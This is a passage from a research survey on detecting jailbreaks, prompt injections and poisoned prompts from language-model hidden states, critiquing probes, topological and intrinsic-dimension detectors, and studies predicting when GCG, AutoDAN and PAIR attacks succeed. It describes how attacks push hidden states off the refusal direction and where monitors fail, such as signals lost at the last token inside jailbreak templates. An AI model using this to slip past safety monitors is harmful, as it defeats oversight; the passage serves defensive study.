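To study how hidden states change between layers, Fay and colleagues made a separate cloud for each prompt, in which each point represents one entry of the hidden state instead of a whole prompt. The point's coordinates are the entry's values in two successive layers. If the first three entries are 1, 2 and −1 in one layer and 1.1, 2 and −0.5 in the next, the points are (1, 1.1), (2, 2) and (−1, −0.5). Most entries change little between successive layers, so their points lie near a diagonal line. The points for entries that change a lot lie further from the line and can form loops.

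The researchers compared the total lifetime of the loops in 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. Clean prompts had the higher total in the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, but poisoned prompts overtook them around layer 12 in Mistral and around layer 15 or later in Llama. In Phi-3 3.8B, clean prompts stayed ahead throughout. The difference between clean and poisoned prompts remained after the researchers rescaled the entries to have the same average and spread, but it disappeared when they shuffled the entries so that the two coordinates no longer matched. The difference therefore depends on how particular entries change from one layer to the next. It was much harder to distinguish from the shuffled control when the layers were ten apart.

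This measure depends on the choice of axes, unlike the distances between prompts. Rotating all the hidden states in the same way would preserve these distances, but it would mix each state's entries and could create or remove loops. Since the residual stream has no preferred axes, it is unclear what the loops represent in the model's computation.

Fay and colleagues also propose a way to find the most informative layers without knowing which prompts are poisoned. Layers where the loop measure varied most over all prompts tended to be those with the largest difference between the two classes. For the total lifetime of the loops, the rank correlation was 0.78 in Mistral, 0.50 in Phi-3 and 0.93 in Llama 3 8B. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a fraction p of the prompts is poisoned, the averages of the two classes differ by δ, and w is the average variance within a class, then

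overall variance = w + p(1 − p)δ²

Half the prompts in the study were poisoned, so the difference between classes added δ²/4 to the variance. If only 1% were poisoned, it would add about δ²/100, roughly 25 times less. The method would probably work much worse in ordinary use, where attacks are rare.

In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) made clouds from the tokens of a prompt, treating two tokens as close if they give each other a lot of attention. They studied six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2, with 20 to 50 prompts per condition. The attacks were prefixes that told the model to perform badly or to ignore its instructions. Tsai and colleagues also call their finding topological compression, but their loops changed in the opposite way from those in the first study. With the attacks, loops tended to form at smaller distances and close sooner.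 The largest number of loops present at any one distance was also higher with the prefixes meant to lower performance. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first study measures distances between prompts and the second measures attention between tokens, but for the same reason the second doesn't replicate the first. The attacked prompts were longer than the clean ones, and the study had no harmless prefix for comparison, so the added length could account for some of the change.

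### Intrinsic dimension

A thin wire bent through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can move only forwards or backwards, even though describing that point's position in the room takes three coordinates. A crumpled sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Similarly, hidden states with 4,096 entries may vary locally in only a few independent directions.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated this number from all the tokens of a single prompt. The method relies on distances to nearby points. In a space of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. When d is large, moving out only slightly further takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is only a little further away than the nearest. If r₁ and r₂ are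 a token's distances to these two neighbours and the prompt has N tokens, the simplest estimate is

d = N / (sum of ln(r₂ / r₁) over all tokens)

If r₂ is always twice r₁, the estimate is 1.4. If r₂ is always 10% larger than r₁, the estimate is 10.5. Doubling every vector leaves the ratios unchanged, so the overall length of the vectors does not affect the estimate. The researchers used a version based on the second and fourth neighbours, and two other estimators gave similar results.

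They first studied 2,244 ordinary texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Shuffling the tokens, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, raised the peak. Texts that were harder for the model to predict also tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the intrinsic dimension at every layer to separate malicious from harmless prompts. It was 90 to 95% accurate, depending on the dataset, and outperformed Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two widely used safety classifiers, on the same data. Another classifier, which used the uncertainty of the model's predictions at each layer, did about as well. Intrinsic dimension may therefore work largely because malicious prompts differ from ordinary ones in how predictable they are. The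 labels also record only whether a prompt is malicious, not whether it succeeded.

The researchers recommend at least about 500 tokens for the estimate. This excludes most plain harmful requests, which are often a single sentence, and most requests with an adversarial suffix, which usually adds a few dozen tokens. The estimate is better suited to long role-play prompts, many-shot jailbreaks and injections in long documents.

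The result also depends on which points are measured. Shuffling raises the intrinsic dimension when the points are the tokens of a single prompt, but earlier work found that it lowers the dimension when the points are the last tokens of many prompts. Claiming that an attack raises or lowers the dimension of the hidden states is therefore incomplete without specifying which points were measured.

### Curvature and a detector outside the model

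Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, combine a form of intrinsic dimension with a measure of how sharply a text turns from one word to the next. For a prompt's k nearest neighbours, let μ be the average distance and w the distance to the furthest of them. The basic estimate of the local dimension is

local dimension = μ / (w − μ)

If the average distance is 0.9 and the furthest neighbour is at 1, the estimate is 9. CurvaLID multiplies this by k, which changes the scale but not the ranking of prompts. For two successive words with vectors u and v and an angle θ between them (in radians),

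curvature = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

Two vectors of length 2 at right angles give a curvature of 1.57. If both have length 4, the curvature is 3.14, so this measure depends on vector length.

CurvaLID detects about 99% of adversarial prompts and trains in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Yung and colleagues train a separate, small neural network to recognise which of several harmless datasets a prompt comes from, and compute both measures from that network's internal vectors rather than from the attacked model's hidden states. The detector can therefore protect closed models. But a prompt gets the same score whichever model receives it, so the score can't explain why the same jailbreak works much more often on some models than on others.

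## What classifiers on hidden states detect

Researchers often find that a classifier trained on hidden states can almost always tell attacks from ordinary prompts, and conclude that attacks produce distinctive hidden states. For example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small classifiers on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) The paper concludes that hidden states already contain safety-relevant information in linearly separable form.

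High accuracy shows that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produce different hidden states, but any two sets of different texts would do the same. Jailbreaks usually differ from ordinary prompts in length, vocabulary, format and source as well as in purpose, and a classifier uses whichever differences best separate its training examples.

### The case for a distinctive trace

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) tested the idea on eight models. Three were base models without safety training (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), and three were instruction-tuned models from the same families. The seventh was an "abliterated" Llama, a version with its safety mechanisms removed. The eighth, Mamba 2.8B, keeps a running summary of the text that it updates with each token, instead of using attention layers as a transformer does.

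For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all the prompts into a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Each number x in it belongs to one prompt i, one token position t and one vector entry k. They then approximated the table as a sum of 20 patterns:

x(i, t, k) ≈ a₁(i) b₁(t) c₁(k) + a₂(i) b₂(t) c₂(k) + … + a₂₀(i) b₂₀(t) c₂₀(k)

b₁ gives the strength of the first pattern at each token position, c₁ its strength in each entry, and a₁ its strength in each prompt. If these are 3, 0.5 and 2, the pattern contributes 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 to the value at that position, entry and prompt. The values a₁(i) to a₂₀(i) summarise prompt i in 20 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label the prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.

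F1 scores were high in all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt became separable in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis take this consistency as evidence that adversarial intent leaves a stable signature. They also caution that a layer where the prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

The range of models also suggests a simpler explanation, that the classifiers detect differences between the texts themselves. A base model like GPT-J has no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass, so the separation there must come from the texts. Early layers have also done little of the processing needed to identify a prompt's purpose. Length could contribute too, because the tensor needs the same number of token positions for every prompt, so shorter prompts are padded. The study reports no comparison with a classifier given only the text.

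In a second experiment, Kadali and Papalexakis used the classifiers to disrupt jailbreaks in the abliterated Llama. Whenever a layer's classifier gave a probability above 0.7 that the prompt was a jailbreak, the model skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got normal answers. Skipping only the attention outputs stopped 61 jailbreaks, and 92 harmless prompts still got normal answers.

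These results are limited evidence about the skipped layers, because the study counts truncated, repetitive or incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successful defences, and skipping layers can easily produce such answers. Answers to most harmless prompts may have stayed intact only because the classifiers rarely triggered on those prompts. Skipping the same layers on harmless prompts would show whether the damage is specific to jailbreaks.

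The training and test jailbreaks also come from the same public collection of jailbreaks found online. Most use personas, role play or orders to ignore safety rules, and neither set includes GCG or PAIR attacks. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the classifiers would handle other kinds of attack.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues tested how accurate probes are when the source of the data changes. They used seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained each probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful questions from one of two other datasets. The table shows the range of accuracy across models and training sets.

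| Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43.4% |

In the worst case, accuracy fell by 99 points and the probe labelled every HarmBench prompt harmless. A general detector of harm should not fail like this on plainly worded harmful requests.

The probes may still have learned something about harm. Each new dataset contains only one kind of prompt, and the probes kept their threshold from training. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above zero, and on new data harmful prompts score about −1 and harmless ones about −3. Its accuracy on the harmful prompts would be 0%, even though it scored them all above the harmless ones.

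In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) also measured the ranking. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and repeatedly trained a classifier on all but one dataset, then tested it on the one left out. The AUC for familiar data comes from ordinary cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset are used for both training and testing.

| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, left-out datasets |
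|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ranking gets worse on unfamiliar data but stays far better than guessing, so the near-total failure in the earlier test is probably due in large part to its fixed threshold and narrow training data. Part of Fomin's drop may also come from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. The averages combine very different results. In one dataset of injections against AI agents, the classifier for Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

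Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time using Llama's hidden states. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is often enough to give the right label. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset improved detection by 21 points on one left-out dataset, worsened it by 34 on another, and slightly lowered the overall result. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information about source therefore seems to overlap with the information about attacks.

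A probe can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.98 on nine held-out attack datasets. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, they caught between 5% and 78% of the attacks, with an average of 31%. The average rose to 51% when the researchers added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B instead improved the AUC about as much, but did not help at the 1% threshold on Llama. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

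### Wording and meaning

Wang and colleagues' word-count classifier performed almost as well as their probes on familiar data, so classifying such data hardly requires a language model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) similarly reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data from words and word pairs alone. Hidden states helped more with judging sentiment, where a phrase such as "not bad" reverses the meaning of its words. They gave an AUC of 0.97 on that task, compared with 0.83 from the text.

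Two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons, so matching the accuracy of a word-count classifier doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording. The harmless rewrites that kept the phrasing of harmful requests test this more directly. The probes did much worse than chance on these rewrites, so they must have relied on the phrasing itself as a sign of harm. Their accuracy recovered once paraphrases changed that phrasing.

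One weakness is that the researchers told GPT-4o to replace dangerous terms with similar-sounding harmless ones. Their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The paraphrases may therefore have restored normal English as well as removed suspicious phrasing, and some of the recovery could come from the restored English.

A separate test used XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes labelled 40 to 80% of the questions malicious.

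Kadali and Papalexakis found a jailbreak signature in early layers and in base models. Wang and colleagues also found that probes on the first layer were 94 to 98% accurate on familiar data, but only 23 to 33% accurate on AdvBench, and that base models gave almost the same results as their safety-trained versions. Separation in early layers and consistency across models are therefore what we would expect if the classifiers mostly detect features of the text.

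The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, correctly labelling at least 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 99.8% of the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they did not report the same test on the harmless rewrites or on XSTest, so the models could have used some of the same cues as the probes.

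Tsatsos (2026) gives a partial reply in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe questions with unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person, that use the same alarming words. Words that appear in both classes don't reveal whether a question is safe. Tsatsos also tested each probe on types of question absent from its training data. The probes, trained on four base models, had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. Hidden states therefore contain information about meaning that is hard to get from word counts. Since these were base models, most of this information probably comes from general language training.

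The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate set of requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. The probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84 there, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to respond partly to whether a request is harmful and partly to whether it sounds harmful.

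### Position and length in prompt injection

Classifiers for indirect prompt injection can use different shortcuts. An AI agent may read several emails or files during a task, and in a test environment the injected text tends to arrive at predictable moments and make the document longer. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a classifier without the words or the hidden states, using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the text. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98.

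Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with two matched versions of the same moment, one without the injection and one with a harmless notice in the attack's format. The standard probes, trained only on conversations that contained an attack, flagged most of these matched versions too. They then retrained the probes with both kinds of matched example. The table gives the median share that the probes flagged across six models.

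| Text the agent has just read | Standard probe | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same document without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| Attack without its usual format | 98% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the training examples. When trained on the old data, the new classifier still flagged 59% of the documents without an injection and 95% of the harmless notices. In applications absent from the training data, the retrained probes still raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of attacks without the usual format, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

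Good performance on matched examples doesn't prove that a classifier needs hidden states. A text classifier trained on the same data distinguished documents with an injection from matching documents without one at least as well as the probes did. Hidden states helped more with detecting attacks that lacked the usual format and with using the same threshold across applications.

### Signals before the last token

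A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. Doda trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token of plain harmful and harmless requests. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, the probes missed between 118 and 328 of 900 prompts, depending on the model. Making the probes up to 16 times wider did not reliably help.

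Doda then applied the same probes at earlier tokens. A search found the original request word for word in only 35 to 55% of the missed prompts. In all the prompts where it was found, the probe's highest score within the request was above the alarm threshold, averaging 0.95 or more, while the score at the last token averaged between 0.12 and 0.17. For plain harmful requests, the score stayed high to the end. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is present in the middle of the prompt but that the probe no longer detects it at the end.

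An obvious remedy is max-pooling, which uses the highest score at any token. This caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every safe XSTest question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest score in those safe questions averaged 0.998, about the same as in the missed harmful requests. A high peak is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the request. Doda could test whether it did by comparing the peak inside the request with the peak in an equally long stretch of the jailbreak template.

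Doda's alternative is to look at how the hidden states change over the whole prompt. PCA first reduces each one to 64 numbers. Doda then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each model assumes that the text is always in one of two unobserved conditions. Each condition has its own typical range of hidden states, and there is a fixed probability of switching between conditions at the next token. For a prompt of T tokens,

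score = (log-probability under the harmful model − log-probability under the harmless model) / T

A 50-token prompt with log-probabilities of −4,900 and −5,000 has a score of 2, so it resembles the harmful prompts more. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

| Share flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, last-token probe | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
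| Jailbreaks, trajectory model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe XSTest questions, last-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Safe XSTest questions, trajectory model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory models caught more jailbreaks with fewer false alarms, so the prompt as a whole contains information that the last-token probe misses. But Doda did not test harmless requests inside the jailbreak templates. If the model fitted to harmful prompts allows a wider range of hidden states, it will give a higher probability to almost any unusual text, and the templates could then trigger an alarm even when they contain a harmless request. Longer prompts also tended to score higher in most groups, with correlations of up to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a way to study the probe's failures, not as a finished detector.

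### Separating the goal from the framing

If probes respond to phrasing, researchers can try to separate phrasing from content. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, distinguish a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the user presents it). They had GPT-4.1 write prompts that combine the same goal with several framings and the same framing with several goals. Adding plainly worded versions brought the total to 6,269 prompts.

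ReDAct is a small network trained to turn each hidden state into two vectors, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. Training makes the goal vectors similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing vectors similar for prompts with the same framing. It also discourages overlap between the two vectors and requires that together they contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden state.

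The vectors only partly separated the goal from the framing. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vectors, the framing explained 22% and the goal 18%, so these vectors varied almost as much with the goal as with the framing. Farzam and colleagues did not aim for complete separation, because some framings only make sense with certain goals.

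The detector FrameShield learns the normal range of framing vectors from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags prompts outside that range. The version that chooses the best layer was 74 to 94% accurate across eight models. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses hidden states, was 59 to 75% accurate on the same data.

This partly answers the criticism from Wang and colleagues. A detector can reasonably use framing, since framing is what the attacker changes to get past the model's refusal. The varied pairs also make it harder for ReDAct to rely on topic alone. But a detector based on framing would probably also flag a harmless request framed the same way, and the published scores don't report that case separately. Farzam and colleagues also don't report results for a text classifier trained on the same prompts, so we can't tell how much FrameShield gains from using hidden states.

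### The controls a study needs

The most useful control is to test four versions of each prompt, with a harmful or harmless request and with or without the jailbreak template. Suppose a classifier gives these average scores:

| | Plain | In a jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Harmful request | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The jailbreak template raises the classifier's score by 0.6 whether or not the request is harmful, while a harmful request raises it by only 0.2, so the classifier mainly detects templates. Researchers who compared only plain harmless prompts with harmful jailbreaks would see scores of 0.1 and 0.9 and could easily conclude that the classifier detects harm.

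*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar comparison for attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. It pairs each opening with harmless questions and measures how often the detector gives a false alarm. The paper also tests whether the detector relies on surface cues by checking the effects of common tokens, shortened harmless questions and template length. It reports detection separately for attacks that produced harmful answers, because catching attacks that would have failed anyway has little benefit.

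Researchers should also run the same four versions through a text classifier trained on the same data as the probe, and through a classifier given only length and position. If either does as well as the probe, the result provides little evidence about the model's internal processing. Testing an early layer and a base model also helps. If the probe works equally well there, the difference it detects probably doesn't depend on safety training, so it can't be evidence that the attack has defeated that training.

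Researchers should also leave whole datasets and types of attack out of training, and report both the AUC and the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. They should choose the threshold without using the test data. Kramár and colleagues used different kinds of prompt for training their Gemini probes, setting the threshold and testing. Even good results on unfamiliar data don't show that a detector can withstand an attacker, who can optimise a prompt until its hidden states look harmless.

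## Whether the shift separates successful attacks from failed ones

Researchers usually train detectors without using attack outcomes, but they have to compare successful attacks with failed ones to explain why attacks work. Some studies predict whether a particular prompt will succeed. Others predict whether a suffix tends to succeed across many requests, or whether attacks succeed more often under one condition, such as a particular system prompt, than under another.

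Correlations across single prompts aren't directly comparable with correlations across suffix averages, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose a suffix's push accounts for 10% of the variation in whether single prompts succeed (a correlation of 0.32) and the rest is independent chance. Averaging over 100 requests cuts the variance due to chance to a hundredth of its original size. The push then accounts for about 92% of the variation between suffixes, a correlation of 0.96. A suffix's push can therefore correlate almost perfectly with its average success rate and still be a poor predictor of whether a single prompt succeeds.

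### Movement towards harmless prompts

An early version of the claim came from Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (a different team from the one behind N-GLARE). They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with similar wording, recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last input token, and used PCA to reduce each hidden state to two numbers. If a is the centre of the harmless prompts in this plane and c the centre of the harmful ones, then

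acceptance direction = (a − c) / ‖a − c‖

The acceptance direction is roughly the refusal direction reversed and projected onto two dimensions. The researchers then ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 100 harmful requests and sorted the resulting prompts into successes and failures. The table gives each group's average distance from the harmless centre, measured along the acceptance direction.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG, failed / succeeded | AutoDAN, failed / succeeded | PAIR, failed / succeeded |
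|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.5 | 39.0 / 31.7 | no failures / 18.3 | 15.7 / 17.2 |

In the three Llama models, successful attacks ended closer to the harmless centre than failed ones for every method. In Llama 2 7B, where the two centres are about 90 apart, successful GCG prompts moved halfway from the harmful centre to the harmless one, while failed ones moved only a fifth of the way. In Llama 3 8B, where the centres are 75 apart, successful and failed GCG prompts differed by only 2.3. Some averages come from very few prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on only one of the 100 requests in Llama 3 8B, and GCG failed on only one in Vicuna.

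How close successful prompts are to the harmless centre depends on the attack. On Llama 2 7B, the failed PAIR prompts were closer to it (37.5) than the successful GCG prompts (45.5), so a threshold that worked for GCG would misclassify many failed PAIR prompts as successes. PAIR's rewriting may make a request look harmless without getting a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues also count irrelevant answers as failures. If a suffix turns a harmful request into a request for a joke, the hidden state should move towards the harmless prompts, but the attack still counts as a failure.

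Gemma and Vicuna don't fit the pattern well. With PAIR on Gemma, the successful prompts were slightly further from the harmless centre than the failed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training in Gemma, whose hidden states hardly separate harmful from harmless prompts. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts made up only 8% of the variation in Gemma, compared with at least 43% in Llama 2 7B. In Vicuna, GCG worked on 99 of 100 requests even though the successful prompts' distance from the harmless centre rose from 14.5 to 31.7, so movement towards the harmless prompts is not necessary for success in every model.

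The way the searches ended may also exaggerate the difference. GCG and AutoDAN stopped as soon as a prompt worked, so Lin and colleagues measured each successful prompt when it succeeded and each failed one at the end of a full search. They repeated the experiment without early stopping and report that their conclusion still holds. However, the difference for GCG fell from 27.1 to 13.3 in Llama 2 7B and from 21.4 to 6.0 in Llama 2 13B. In Gemma and Vicuna, the successful GCG prompts were now slightly further from the harmless centre than the failed ones.

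All these figures are group averages. They don't show how much the successes and failures overlap, so we can't use them to judge how reliably the distance would predict the outcome of a single attack.

### Three measures and a million pairs

In their 2025 study of suffixes, Ball and colleagues tested whether the shift predicts if a given suffix will succeed on a given request. They used 100 harmful requests and generated 100 GCG suffixes for each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on every request, which gave a million pairs per model. For Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, they took one existing suffix per request from a public archive. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge the answers.

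They used the suffix push and the orthogonal shift defined earlier, along with a measure of the request by itself. **Refusal connectivity** is h · r, the dot product of the plain request's hidden state with the refusal direction. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability P of success from

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × orthogonal shift + interactions

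Each interaction is the product of two measures and allows the effect of one to depend on the level of the other. The researchers also fitted models with each measure alone. They rescaled the measures to a standard deviation of 1, so each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success for a one-standard-deviation increase.

For push alone on Qwen, the coefficient was 1.21. Since e^1.21 is about 3.4, one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by about 3.4. For example, a 10% probability of success means odds of 1 to 9, which would rise to 3.4 to 9, a probability of about 27%. The next table converts all the coefficients in this way. A factor below 1 means that success becomes less likely.

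| Factor for the odds | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity alone | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Connectivity, joint model | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.80 (not significant) |
| Push alone | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 4.6 |
| Push, joint model | 11.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Orthogonal shift alone | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| Orthogonal shift, joint model | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
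| Pseudo R² of the joint model | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In the joint model, a stronger push was associated with more success in all four language models, and push had the largest effect of the three measures in every model except Vicuna. In Vicuna, connectivity had a slightly larger effect, cutting the odds of success to a quarter. A larger orthogonal shift was also associated with more success in all four models. This is consistent with suffixes acting on more than the refusal direction, but the measure captures only the size of the orthogonal shift, not whether two suffixes moved the hidden state in the same direction.

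Vicuna seems to be an exception, because push alone had almost no effect there, and the slight effect it had was in the wrong direction. This is probably because a request far along the refusal direction leaves more room for a push but is also harder to jailbreak. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and if those requests lie only a short way along the refusal direction, a suffix can succeed on them with hardly any push. The two effects roughly cancel when the regression includes only push, but the effect of push appears once connectivity is added.

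We also can't tell from the coefficients whether success depends on how far the hidden state moved or on where it ended up. Suppose a suffix lowers one request's projection from 10 to 2 and another's from 4 to 2. The pushes are 8 and 2, but both requests end at the same projection. Because push is connectivity minus the final projection, a regression on connectivity and push contains the same information, apart from the interactions, as one on connectivity and the final projection.

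Llama 2 is the other exception. When connectivity was the only predictor, higher connectivity went with slightly more success, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but the effect was no longer significant in the joint model. Orthogonal shift mattered nearly as much as push. Attacks rarely worked on Llama 2, so these estimates depend on few successes.

The regressions used 800,000 pairs for each small model and 8,000 for each large one, but all came from the same 100 requests, so there are at most 100 different values of connectivity. The significance tests appear to treat every pair as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are, especially for connectivity.

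### How well the three measures predict

Pseudo R² describes how much better the fitted probabilities match the outcomes than the overall success rate does. The usual version is

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood using only the overall success rate)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the fitted model gave to the outcomes that occurred. A pseudo R² of 0 means the measures don't improve the prediction, and 1 means they predict perfectly. In a sample where half the attacks succeed, someone with no other information would give every outcome a probability of 50%. A pseudo R² of 0.28 is equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct outcome to about 61%, and 0.07 is equivalent to raising it to about 52%. The three measures therefore help predict whether a suffix will work on a request, but most of the uncertainty remains,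 especially in Vicuna.

The fitted constants support the same conclusion. If we ignore the interactions, a pair with average values on all three measures had about an 8% chance of success on Qwen. Increasing push by one standard deviation raised this to 50%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raised it from about 1% to 2.5%. Push had a clear statistical effect on Llama 3.2, but a suffix with an unusually large push would still nearly always fail.

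Whether a suffix worked on another request depended only slightly on how similar that request was in meaning to the one the suffix was tuned for. Adding similarity to the joint model raised pseudo R² from 0.07 to 0.12 in Vicuna and by less than 0.02 in the other models.

Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes made for one model on another. Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. The results for transfers from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembled those within Qwen, with a pseudo R² of 0.27. For transfers from Qwen to Llama 3.2, none of the three measures had a significant effect, probably because so few attacks succeeded.

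The pattern is clearer for whole suffixes than for single request-suffix pairs. Ball and colleagues averaged each suffix's measures over all the requests and found that suffixes with more push and more orthogonal shift had higher success rates in all four models, even Vicuna, where push alone did not predict the outcome of single pairs. They used the same requests for every suffix, so differences in how easy the requests are do not affect the comparison. Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared whole suffixes when they found a correlation of 0.55 between dominance and success in Gemma 2 2B. Neither finding is enough to predict the outcome of a single attack with much confidence.

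### Predicting success across 35 attack methods

GCG suffixes all come from the same kind of search, so a measure that works for them may not work for other attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The methods included fake dialogues, instructions to begin the answer in a certain way, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, 300 more than the 10,500 that 35 methods would produce, so the total may include the plain requests.

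The researchers ran the prompts on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and used the HarmBench classifier to label each answer. The typical method succeeded on only 2% of requests in Llama 3.2 3B and 26% in Ministral 8B. For each model, they then collected equal numbers of successes and failures and trained probes on the hidden states at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. The probes had to predict whether an attack would succeed, not just recognise it as an attack.

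On new prompts from the same methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for Ministral and the two Llama models, and at least 70% for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. Guessing would be right half the time. Linear probes did nearly as well as small neural networks.

Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the attack method. Success rates varied a lot between methods, and one role-play prompt worked on more than 90% of requests with Ministral. Suppose half the prompts use a method that works 90% of the time and half use one that works 10% of the time. A probe that only recognised the method could then predict outcomes with 90% accuracy, without detecting any difference between successful and failed prompts from the same method. The random split also puts the same requests, combined with different attacks, in both the training and test sets, so a probe could learn which requests attacks tend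 to succeed on. A useful baseline would predict each outcome from the average success rates of the method and the request.

Kirch and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence by training probes on nine of the ten most successful attack methods and testing them on the tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method was often worse than guessing. The average was typically under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. Probes trained on Ministral were consistently more accurate on unseen methods. Ministral had no explicit safety training, so an attack's success on it may depend less on getting past a refusal and more on something common to all the methods, such as whether the model understands the prompt.

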